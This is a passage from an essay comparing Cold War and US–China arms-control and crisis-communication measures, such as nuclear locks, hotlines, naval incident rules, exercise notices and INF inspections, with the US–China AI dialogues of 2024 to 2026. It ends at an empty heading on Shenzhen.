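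Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks on its nuclear weapons too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could also kill Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American precautions at an arms control conference in Michigan, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would take similar ones. Informal meetings of scientists probably also spread the idea, though the record of those meetings is thin. The Americans shared the principle and the reasons for adopting it, but kept secret the circuits, the codes and the way the lock connected to the rest of the warhead, because these details could have revealed how American weapons worked and helped a thief defeat the lock.

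In "Keep your enemies safer" (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses the case to ask when states help their rivals with nuclear safety. He argues that the answer depends on the technology as well as political will. A state can share a simple device by describing the idea, but a complicated one depends on know-how that engineers pass on by working together, which takes trust between them and puts more secrets at risk. The first American locks were simple, some little more than combination locks, and a competent Soviet engineer who heard about them could design his own.

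Sharing the idea of a lock also meant that the Soviets did not have to trust what the Americans said about their intentions. Soviet engineers could judge for themselves whether a lock was useful and build one with their own parts.

The Soviet Union eventually installed its own locks. It is unclear how much the American hints contributed, because the Soviet Union already had strong reasons to fear disobedient officers and in the early 1960s kept many of its warheads apart from the missiles. American officials learned little in return about Soviet precautions, so they could not tell whether their hints had made Soviet weapons safer. The episode therefore supports Sheehan's hope that rivals can learn safety methods from each other more than it supports the argument for visibility.

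### China and Pakistan

The same approach had less success with China and Pakistan. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says other circumstances tended to favour sharing in both cases, but attributes the difficulty partly to a lack of earlier contact between experts.

US contact with China was mostly on other subjects. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of Los Alamos, dates scientific cooperation to the political opening of the early 1970s, with work on nuclear science, power and civil safety following soon after. He describes China as a latecomer eager to learn. The two countries' weapons laboratories began working together only in the mid-1990s, and the programme collapsed within about five years amid American accusations that China had stolen warhead designs. In *Technical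 Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, Brandt and Hecker (2023) describe a later effort, from 2014 to 2020, that Stanford and Chinese agencies built on older friendships between scientists. It dealt with dangers such as nuclear terrorism, which the two sides could discuss without talking about their own warheads.

The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since the September 2001 attacks on securing Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, including training and equipment for guards. It also reported that the United States had decided against sharing the electronic locks known as PALs because of legal restrictions. Pakistani officials suspected that American hardware in their warheads might contain a hidden off switch. According to RAND, American policymakers also worried that if Pakistan had more confidence in its locks, it would keep its weapons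 closer to readiness, which could raise the overall risk of war.

So contact is only one of several explanations. The law treated Pakistan differently from the Soviet Union, the locks of the 1990s were far more complicated than those of 1962, and espionage damaged relations with China. Three countries are too few to separate these causes. Contact seems to have mattered least in the Soviet case, which went best, since McNaughton could describe a lock in a speech without knowing anyone in Moscow. It matters more for the complicated methods that Ding has in mind.

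### How far AI resembles these cases

Three conditions made sharing with the Soviet Union possible: some prior contact, a method that Americans could describe without revealing a weapon design, and a benefit to the United States from Soviet safety. AI researchers in the US and China meet the first condition fairly well, since they read each other's papers and have met at many unofficial dialogues. The officials who would have to approve an exchange have much weaker ties. RAND recommends building those relationships now, without waiting for an ambitious project, because cooperation may need them later. They also need upkeep. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has derailed official US–China engagement on nuclear security, ten years after the two governments opened a centre for it near Beijing. Experts still met there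 in July 2026.

Under the second condition, AI safety methods fall into two groups. A government can explain how it collects reports of accidents, or who may stop a release, without revealing how to build a better model. The Americans might learn more than they give away on these subjects, since by early 2025 all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting. Technical methods are harder to separate from capability. A PAL does not make a bomb more powerful, but training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a common way to make it behave well, also makes it more useful. Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar drawback. RAND therefore favours the non-technical subjects. It accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American techniques anyway, but thinks that a lead of even a few months could matter.

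On the third condition, a serious AI accident in either country could harm people in the other. Both countries also write about many of the same dangers. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. They sensibly left out international declarations, which governments write partly to impress foreigners. But the overlap doesn't measure how worried anyone is, and the American documents included a Biden order that Trump has since revoked.

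Sharing AI safeguards is less certain to benefit the giver than sharing nuclear locks was, because armies and power companies will use an AI system more widely if it is safer. American officials had a similar concern about Pakistan's nuclear weapons. PALs had some of this effect in the United States too, since they made it easier to leave nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe. Sharing a safeguard with China could make each Chinese system less likely to fail while increasing the number of places where a failure would be serious.

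Another difference is that the American government owned its locks and could decide what to say about them, while companies own most of the important AI methods. They may want to keep these methods secret from American competitors as much as from Chinese ones.

McNaughton also had a working device to describe. Engineers knew what a nuclear weapon had to do before it could explode, and could build a lock to prevent it. Nobody yet has an equally dependable lock for an advanced AI model, so the US and Chinese delegations would mostly be comparing partial methods and failures. Their talks would probably resemble the missile defence talks more closely, in which Americans were trying to explain a danger. Those talks took a long time. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation began to soften his position in 1964, and his government signed the treaty eight years later.

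## Hotlines, notifications and inspections

American and Soviet scientists spent years trying to change each other's minds about missile defence. Over the same decades, their governments agreed on narrower measures that did not depend on persuasion: a direct line between their leaders, rules for warships that met at sea, advance notice of military exercises and, eventually, inspections of missile factories. Each measure disclosed something different, and some worked much better than others.

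### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a message between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take hours to arrive. The following June, their governments agreed to set up a direct line that cut this to minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. It was a teletype, and the American end was in the Pentagon. The designers wanted leaders to write to each other because a phone call invited hasty answers and mistranslation. A leader learned only what the other chose to write, and most of that could have been written whether or not it was true.

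Neither Washington nor Moscow has published a list of the times they used their hotline. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, count 11 known episodes during the Cold War, beginning with the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967. The leaders used it again in the India–Pakistan war of 1971 and the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. International Business Times' *Moscow-Washington Hotline* adds the Turkish invasion of Cyprus in 1974 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Only the correspondence from 1967 is easily available to researchers.

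Kosygin and Johnson exchanged 19 messages over six days. One exchange shows the hotline working as its designers had hoped. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship in the Mediterranean. Johnson told Kosygin what had happened and that American aircraft were on their way to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not take them for an attack on Egypt. Kosygin, who hadn't heard about the incident, passed the news to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

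Another exchange corrected a false belief, but the Americans didn't know it had been corrected. Soviet newspapers had reported that American planes were fighting alongside Israel. Johnson complained on 6 June and pointed out that Kosygin knew where the American aircraft carriers were. Moscow asked its own ships in the area, which confirmed that no American planes had taken part, and the newspapers dropped the charge. But Kosygin never told Johnson what the ships had reported, and American diplomats kept rebutting the story for days.

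The line could also carry threats. On 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria, Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union would take action, "including military", unless Israel stopped. Six messages followed in little more than three hours. The Americans made no counter-threat and assured him that Israel was about to stop, which it did. The Soviets had not used the line in the three weeks before the war, when an exchange might have done the most good.

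The Federation of American Scientists' *Hotline* credits the hotline with preventing a misreading of American fleet movements. Simon and Simon only partly accept Johnson's claim that it eased tensions. They also see a drawback in its speed, because leaders could answer each other before their diplomats had reported. On the last day of the war, Moscow told a KGB officer to find out informally how Washington would respond to Soviet intervention. He had lunch with an American official to find out, but by then the leaders had settled the matter.

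*Was There Really a Red Telephone Hotline During the Cold War* finds no evidence that the line ever averted a nuclear disaster. Such evidence would be hard to produce, since nobody can show how Soviet commanders would have interpreted the American planes on 8 June without Johnson's message. The hotline probably both made some misreadings less likely and gave leaders a faster way to threaten each other.

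### Rules for warships

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped each other on purpose and their pilots flew mock attacks. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making low passes near the carrier *Essex*, killing its whole crew. The United States had proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. In *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, Redden and Saunders (2012) give three reasons for the agreement that followed: both sides feared that an incident could escalate, the growing Soviet navy now watched American ships much as the Americans watched Soviet ones, and relations in general were improving.

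The US and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It banned mock attacks, shining lights at a ship's bridge and dropping objects near ships, and it required surveillance vessels to keep a safe distance. The Soviet side wanted to specify that distance in figures, but the Americans refused. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* says the dispute was still open 45 years later. Complaints went through naval attachés in the two capitals instead of through diplomats, and delegations from both navies met every year to review them.

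At these meetings each navy learned which of its habits the other found threatening. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts examples that John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, gave in 1983. Lehman said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting and it stopped. The Soviet officers disliked how American fighters approached their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. Few other Cold War episodes so directly show one side responding to the other's stated worries.

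The best-known figures on incidents are in Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012), which reports that they fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo takes these figures from an article by a retired admiral, and it's unclear what counted as an incident. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, Winkler's book on the subject lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 involving the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. That is about seven a year up to 2016, so the two counts must use different definitions. A clearer sign is that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 war without a serious incident.

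The fall could have had other causes. In 1972 the superpowers were on better terms, and the United States was leaving Vietnam, where the war had brought the two fleets close together. The collapse in relations after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 allows a rough test. The following April the Americans complained of six violations in eight days against one ship, the *Harlan County*, in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting in protest, but a Pentagon lawyer argued that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and the delegation flew to Moscow. The Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan, and the Americans refused the usual lavish entertainment.

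In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the Americans and Japanese searching for the wreck. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). Two years later Lehman, quoted by FAS, said that incidents were still "way down" from the 1960s. If better relations alone had caused the decline, incidents should have risen again by then.

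The agreement did not limit either side's fleet. Lehman praised it while he was trying to build a 600-ship navy and the Soviet Union was building its first large aircraft carriers. It also did not prevent deliberate collisions. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed American ships that were sailing through Soviet waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage. Russian jets flew very close to American destroyers in 2016 and 2017. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) shows that the meetings were still taking place that year despite these incidents.

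### Notice of exercises

From a distance, a large military exercise looks much like preparation for an invasion. Soviet manoeuvres helped to disguise the build-up before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to announce their larger exercises in advance. They agreed on much stricter terms in Stockholm in 1986.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
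|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 km wide along its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | Voluntary | Compulsory from 17,000 troops |
| Inspection | None | On demand, up to three a year in each country |

The Helsinki rules worked least well when they were most needed. In September 1981, while the Solidarity trade union was challenging communist rule in Poland, the Soviet Union held a military exercise nearby with about 100,000 troops. It gave notice, but the United States complained that the notice left out the exercise's name and the number of troops.

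Under the Stockholm rules, a state that doubted another's notice could demand an inspection. The host could not refuse and had to answer within 24 hours and admit a team of up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The team then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both. American officers carried out the first such inspection near Minsk in August 1987.

For decades Moscow had rejected inspections on its soil as spying. It changed position under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985 and wanted to reduce the military burden on the Soviet economy. Relations therefore improved first, which made the inspections possible. By 1987 few Western governments expected a Soviet attack, so the new rules were never tested in the kind of crisis they were designed for.

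In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document, which had replaced the Stockholm rules, to demand that Russia explain the troops it was massing near Ukraine's borders. Russia did not answer, and invaded about two weeks later. Russia's silence was a warning of sorts, though American satellites had already shown the troops.

### Counting missiles

In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the ABM Treaty and an agreement that limited the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites. Both promised not to interfere with these satellites or hide launchers from them, and a joint commission dealt with complaints. Neither government had to admit foreign inspectors or hand over documents, and Moscow would then have accepted little more verification than this.

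Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. The agreement on offensive weapons limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries went on fitting several warheads to each missile. They had wanted to do that anyway, so the limits of satellite photography only partly explain why the agreement didn't cover warheads.

Discovering a violation did not end it quickly either. In 1983 the Americans spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking satellites and admitted the violation only in 1989, when Gorbachev had his own reasons for wanting to end the dispute.

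The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required far more disclosure. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The governments exchanged lists of every missile and its location. Inspectors checked the lists on site, watched crews destroy the missiles, and could return at short notice to places that had held them. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

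Each side also posted inspectors outside one of the other's factories. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20, so American inspectors could X-ray missile containers leaving the plant. A total ban made the rest of the inspection work easier, because after the deadline a single banned missile proved a violation and inspectors did not have to count how many there were.

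Both governments kept some secrets from inspectors. Before destroying a missile, its owner could remove the nuclear warhead and the guidance system, which kept the most sensitive parts hidden and let the owner reuse the nuclear material. The United States had long called for inspections at any suspicious site. When Moscow agreed in 1987, officials in Washington realised that Soviet inspectors could then visit secret American plants, and the United States dropped the demand.

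Regular inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. American officials dated the first tests to 2008, seven years after inspections ended. The timing may be a coincidence, since inspectors could visit only declared sites and a state that wanted to cheat could have worked elsewhere.

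### Two false alarms

In November 1983 NATO practised its procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Headquarters staff exchanged messages and few troops moved, so the Helsinki rules on advance notice did not apply. The fictional war began with Soviet invasions and ended in nuclear strikes on Eastern Europe. US–Soviet relations were very bad at the time. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner two months before, the United States had invaded Grenada in October, and new American missiles that could reach Soviet targets within minutes were about to arrive in West Germany.

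The exercise nearly started a nuclear war, according to The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*. The article draws on a book by the historian Nate Jones, who used newly declassified documents. In this account, Soviet leaders suspected that the exercise might be cover for a real attack and put nuclear forces on alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, learned of the alert and chose not to respond, which may have prevented escalation.

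In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) rejects the near-miss account after working in the archives of several former Warsaw Pact countries. Supporters of that account emphasize RYaN, a Soviet intelligence project meant to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. In 1983 RYaN was nowhere near ready for use, and the Warsaw Pact's observers followed the exercise calmly. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union by 1983, told the head of East German state security that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war". Miles also reports that in June 1983 Andropov told a former American ambassador that a war might begin through miscalculation.

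The records have been slow to emerge. In 2016 a historian still wrote that the exercise, which ran from 7 to 11 November, had started on 2 November. A letter in reply used a declassified air force report to correct him, as Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) shows. According to American documents released in 2021, after Miles had published, Soviet units in East Germany loaded nuclear bombs onto some of their aircraft.

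The loaded aircraft are consistent with both accounts, since a commander may take precautions during a rival's nuclear exercise even if no one in Moscow expects an attack. Miles has the better evidence about the leaders, but the alert suggests that the danger of a mistake was greater further down the chain of command. The hotline could have done little to reduce that danger because it connected only the leaders.

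The scare also affected President Ronald Reagan. He wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech. Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that the war scare helped change his approach, though some of his advisers had wanted a softer tone for months. This is close to what Sheehan and Thorbecke hope for, because a leader learned what the other side feared and became more willing to talk. But his military build-up continued, and the new missiles went to Europe on schedule. If Miles is right, Soviet leaders were also less afraid than Reagan believed.

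In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks before, but the notice had not reached Russian radar crews, and the rocket resembled a missile from an American submarine. It came down near Spitsbergen after 24 minutes. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

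Some specialists, including Pavel Podvig, doubt that Russia came close to a launch. Relations with the West were fairly good in 1995, and a single rocket was an unlikely way to start a war. The incident is still a useful warning about notices, because the information reached the Russian government but not the people who needed it.

### American and Chinese military channels

The United States and China copied several of these measures. In 1998 they set up a hotline between their leaders and signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. In 2008 they added the Defense Telephone Link between their defence ministries.

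On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held its crew for eleven days until the American ambassador negotiated their release. Redden and Saunders write that military contacts then stopped for more than a year, although Pedrozo records that officers held a special meeting in Guam that September to discuss the collision.

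The maritime agreement was vaguer than the one with the Soviet Union, and some American admirals wanted stricter rules. Redden and Saunders think the rules were adequate and the problem was China's motive. Beijing regards American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast as hostile and illegal, while nearly all other countries treat those waters as open. Chinese crews harassed American ships and planes to make surveillance harder and more dangerous, so the risk of an accident was part of the pressure. The Soviet navy, by contrast, watched American ships in the same way and wanted to remain free to do so.

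Pedrozo, who advised the Pentagon during the talks on the maritime agreement, opposed a stricter one, partly because much of the harassment came from fishing boats, cargo ships and civilian patrol vessels, which rules between navies would not bind. In March 2009, for example, two cargo ships tried to catch a cable that the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* was towing, then stopped in front of it, forcing it to make an emergency stop. He also feared that an agreement on the Soviet model would treat China's navy as an equal. That argument is weaker now, because China has three aircraft carriers and had none in service at the time.

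In 2014 and 2015 the two governments agreed on detailed rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. But in the two years to autumn 2023, the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft, more than in the previous decade. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping restored military talks when they met that November, and American officials then reported far fewer risky intercepts, although the rules had not changed.

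The channels were often closed during crises. When US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended several military and law enforcement talks, along with climate talks. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, writes that the Chinese military did not connect the call. China later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

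American officials tend to see a crisis line as most useful when relations are worst, while Beijing has tended to treat contact as something the other side earns by good behaviour. The difference is one of degree, since in 1980 the head of the US Navy wanted to postpone the meeting with the Soviet navy for much the same reason. This difference will matter for the new AI incident channel if an accident happens during a dispute over Taiwan.

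For now the military channels are open. Global Times (2026) reports that officers held the annual maritime talks in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen summit in November, after a round in Hawaii in May. A working group on crisis communication had met in Washington at the start of November. The Chinese navy called the Shanghai exchanges "candid, practical and constructive" (quoted in Arab News, 2026), but that description would fit almost any such meeting. It is more telling that the talks went ahead in the same week that Washington tightened its chip controls, though a dispute over Taiwan would be a harder test.

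### The 2015 pledge on cyber theft

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack into companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying on governments. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking in May 2014 and had threatened sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit.

In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. These groups were breaking into more than 60 networks a month in early 2013 and fewer than ten a month by May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, over a year before the pledge. FireEye linked it to Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure, as well as the agreement itself.

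The count also includes only the intrusions that FireEye detected, so a group that learned to hide better would look the same as one that had stopped. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempts to break into American technology and drug companies within weeks of the pledge. These may have been violations or the remains of operations already under way.

By late 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking the promise. In December prosecutors charged two Chinese men over a hacking campaign that had continued into that year. Beijing denied stealing trade secrets. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, and points out that neither side would trust the other to judge the "intent" behind an intrusion. The two governments also had no agreed way to establish who was behind an intrusion.

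American threats and Xi's control over his own hackers seem to have reduced commercial theft before the pledge, which then seems to have helped keep it low for a while. That would still count as a result of the pledge, but the pledge came with an unusually clear penalty, so the fall in theft does not show that a promise alone would have achieved anything.

### Effect or thaw

Rivals usually sign agreements of this kind when relations are already improving, so a later drop in incidents may be due to the agreement or to the better relations. Periods when relations soured again help to separate these causes, and the two maritime agreements fared differently in them. The Soviet and American navies mostly kept to their rules through the early 1980s. The US–China rules held poorly from 2021 to 2023 and better once the presidents were talking.

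The most likely reason is that Soviet and American captains both wanted to avoid collisions, whereas Beijing wanted to end American surveillance and was willing to take some risk to do so. If so, such measures can reduce accidents that neither government wants, even when relations are bad, but they do much less when one side is using the danger as leverage. The same is true of the hotline, which helped Washington explain its planes on 8 June 1967 but did not restrain Kosygin two days later.

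It is hard to find any effect of these measures on the pace of weapons development. By common estimates, the Soviet Union had about 4,000 nuclear warheads when the hotline opened in 1963 and about 40,000 in 1986. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, the SALT agreements and the Helsinki rules all date from between those years. According to the Pentagon, China's stockpile nearly tripled between 2020 and 2024, when the US and Chinese militaries were talking for only part of the time. The stockpiles might have grown faster without these measures, but there is no evidence of that in their history.

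The INF Treaty is the exception, since it removed a whole class of missiles. Inspections mattered a great deal, but only after both leaders had found reasons to want the missiles gone. Reagan had proposed giving them up in 1981, and Gorbachev came round to the idea after 1985. Inspections then allowed each to act on it without relying on the other's word. The US Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, and would probably not have approved it without inspections.

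The annual naval meetings remain the best precedent for what Sheehan proposes. Year after year, officers who did not trust each other explained what alarmed them, and some of the alarming conduct stopped. But the US Navy gave up very little by changing the way its fighters approached a bomber. A government that holds back an AI system for months of testing gives up much more, and we cannot tell from the naval record whether talks would persuade it to do so.

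## The US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Soviet naval officers met every year to tell each other what alarmed them. The American and Chinese governments have held only two confirmed dialogues on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Their presidents have also discussed AI at summits. Little is public about what anyone said in these meetings, so it is easier to see what the governments agreed than what they learned about each other.

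### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and delegations from the two countries met on 14 May 2024. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, describes who took part. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The science and industry ministries, the planning commission and the internet regulator attended in support.

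Singer (2026), who works with Sheehan at Carnegie, explains in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* why the meeting disappointed the Americans. In Singer's account, the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. That may be slightly too simple, since several of the supporting Chinese agencies regulate or fund AI, but the department in charge manages China's relations with the United States. Geopolitechs compares Beijing's approach to its earlier climate talks with Washington, which also served to steady the wider relationship. Complaints about chip controls are natural in talks of that kind, but the Americans had come for a specialised discussion of risk and considered them off the subject.

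The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Each delegation therefore heard mostly complaints about its own government's conduct, which it must have known about already. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The two sides issued no joint statement and started no joint project.

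Sheehan believes that a delegation can often tell in a dialogue whether the other side has thought hard about a danger. The Geneva talks were a poor test of this because the people leading the Chinese delegation were not the ones who would have known how much thought China had given to extreme risks. The Americans could have concluded that China had done little work on these risks, or only that it had kept its specialists in the background.

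### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at their last meeting, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed on this. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva dialogue with producing the statement. The dialogue did come first, but Biden was about to leave office and both leaders had reason to want something to announce.

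Neither side gave up much by making the statement. The United States already had a policy of keeping a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and no nuclear power has shown much interest in letting a machine make them. American officials did learn that China would take this position publicly, which it had not done when they urged it to earlier that year.

The Lima statement does not define control. A president who has six minutes to respond to a warning from an AI system, and who chooses from options the system has ranked, is still making the decision. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He wants the two governments to agree on red lines and detailed ways to assess the risks, and then to bring in Russia, Britain and France. To agree on red lines, each side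 would have to reveal something about where it uses AI in its nuclear forces, which the Lima statement did not require.

### Two years without a meeting

After Geneva, the governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his administration showed little interest in reviving the dialogue. In that period the two governments argued mainly about chips.

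Each country still learned something about the other's safety work from published research. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, developed its own tests for extreme risks. According to Singer, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled Anthropic's. Clark could make this comparison without an official channel, and he knew the subject well enough to judge the work. Sheehan hopes a dialogue will do something similar, although a laboratory's publications show little about whether its government would act on them.

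At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks, and in Munich in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Meanwhile, new American models were finding software flaws that specialists had missed for decades, and Bessent warned that criminals or others could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale. Interest in talks thus revived after the danger had become easier to see but before the governments resumed contact on it.

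### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at the time, but Bessent counted the planned talks among the visit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment.

The Americans were fairly open about one fear. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state actors" from getting hold of powerful models. This fear is easy to share with a rival because it doesn't involve accusing either government. The Chinese announcement gave no details of what the talks would cover. Before the visit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a wider agenda, saying that the two sides should "check brakes before setting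 off".

Chinese scholars' articles gave American officials a clearer account of Chinese concerns than anything Beijing had said officially about the dialogue, though AI Safety in China cautions that such scholars do not speak for the government. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other, and she asked for a way to communicate about incidents. Four months later, the presidents agreed to set one up. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two sides to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but said China would not accept being brought into a framework that Washington had defined alone.

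Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. They took about eighteen.

### A first round inside the trade talks

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September for the eighth round of their governments' trade consultations, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. AI was one of several subjects the Commerce Ministry mentioned afterwards, including reciprocal tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement, according to 每经网, a Chinese business news site. The ministry called the AI discussion the first under the trade mechanism, which did not include the earlier AI talks in Geneva.

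Bessent told the American news site Axios, in a statement 凤凰网 relayed in Chinese, that he was willing to discuss avoiding common risks and expected to cover both open-weight and closed-weight models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps it on its own computers. Axios also reported that the officials planned several hours of talks in all, including on rare earths, and that lower-level staff might continue until Monday.

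The accounts that followed give little detail. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that the officials discussed a channel for AI concerns. Mueller (2026), in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, quotes Bessent saying they had picked up where they "left off in Beijing". China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", the same adjectives the Commerce Ministry used for the rest of the trade talks. None of the three mentions a danger that either side described or a safeguard that it explained.

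The Chinese state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian gives a likely reason in a post carried by Wallstreetcn, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. People close to the Chinese negotiators told it that time had been very short and that both countries planned to take up specific questions in November. If so, the two countries agreed in the September round to hold a conversation and left its content for later.

### What the presidents agreed in September

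Each government published its own account of the Washington summit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry.

| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
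| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Incident line | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |

The wording matches so closely that officials probably agreed on it and then each substituted their preferred name for the technology. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry still wrote "AI". This difference is harmless in itself, but the two sides were already describing their agreement differently on the day they announced it, and a similar dispute over "incident" or "serious" may cause trouble.

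The agreed wording gives "benefits" and "risks" equal standing, and the quoted passages do not mention safeguards or testing. Under these terms, a delegation could spend a whole meeting on AI in medicine.

The summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). According to the same article, analysts thought the modest results were important because they created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. On 29 September, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue exchanges through the AI dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

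### Shenzhen

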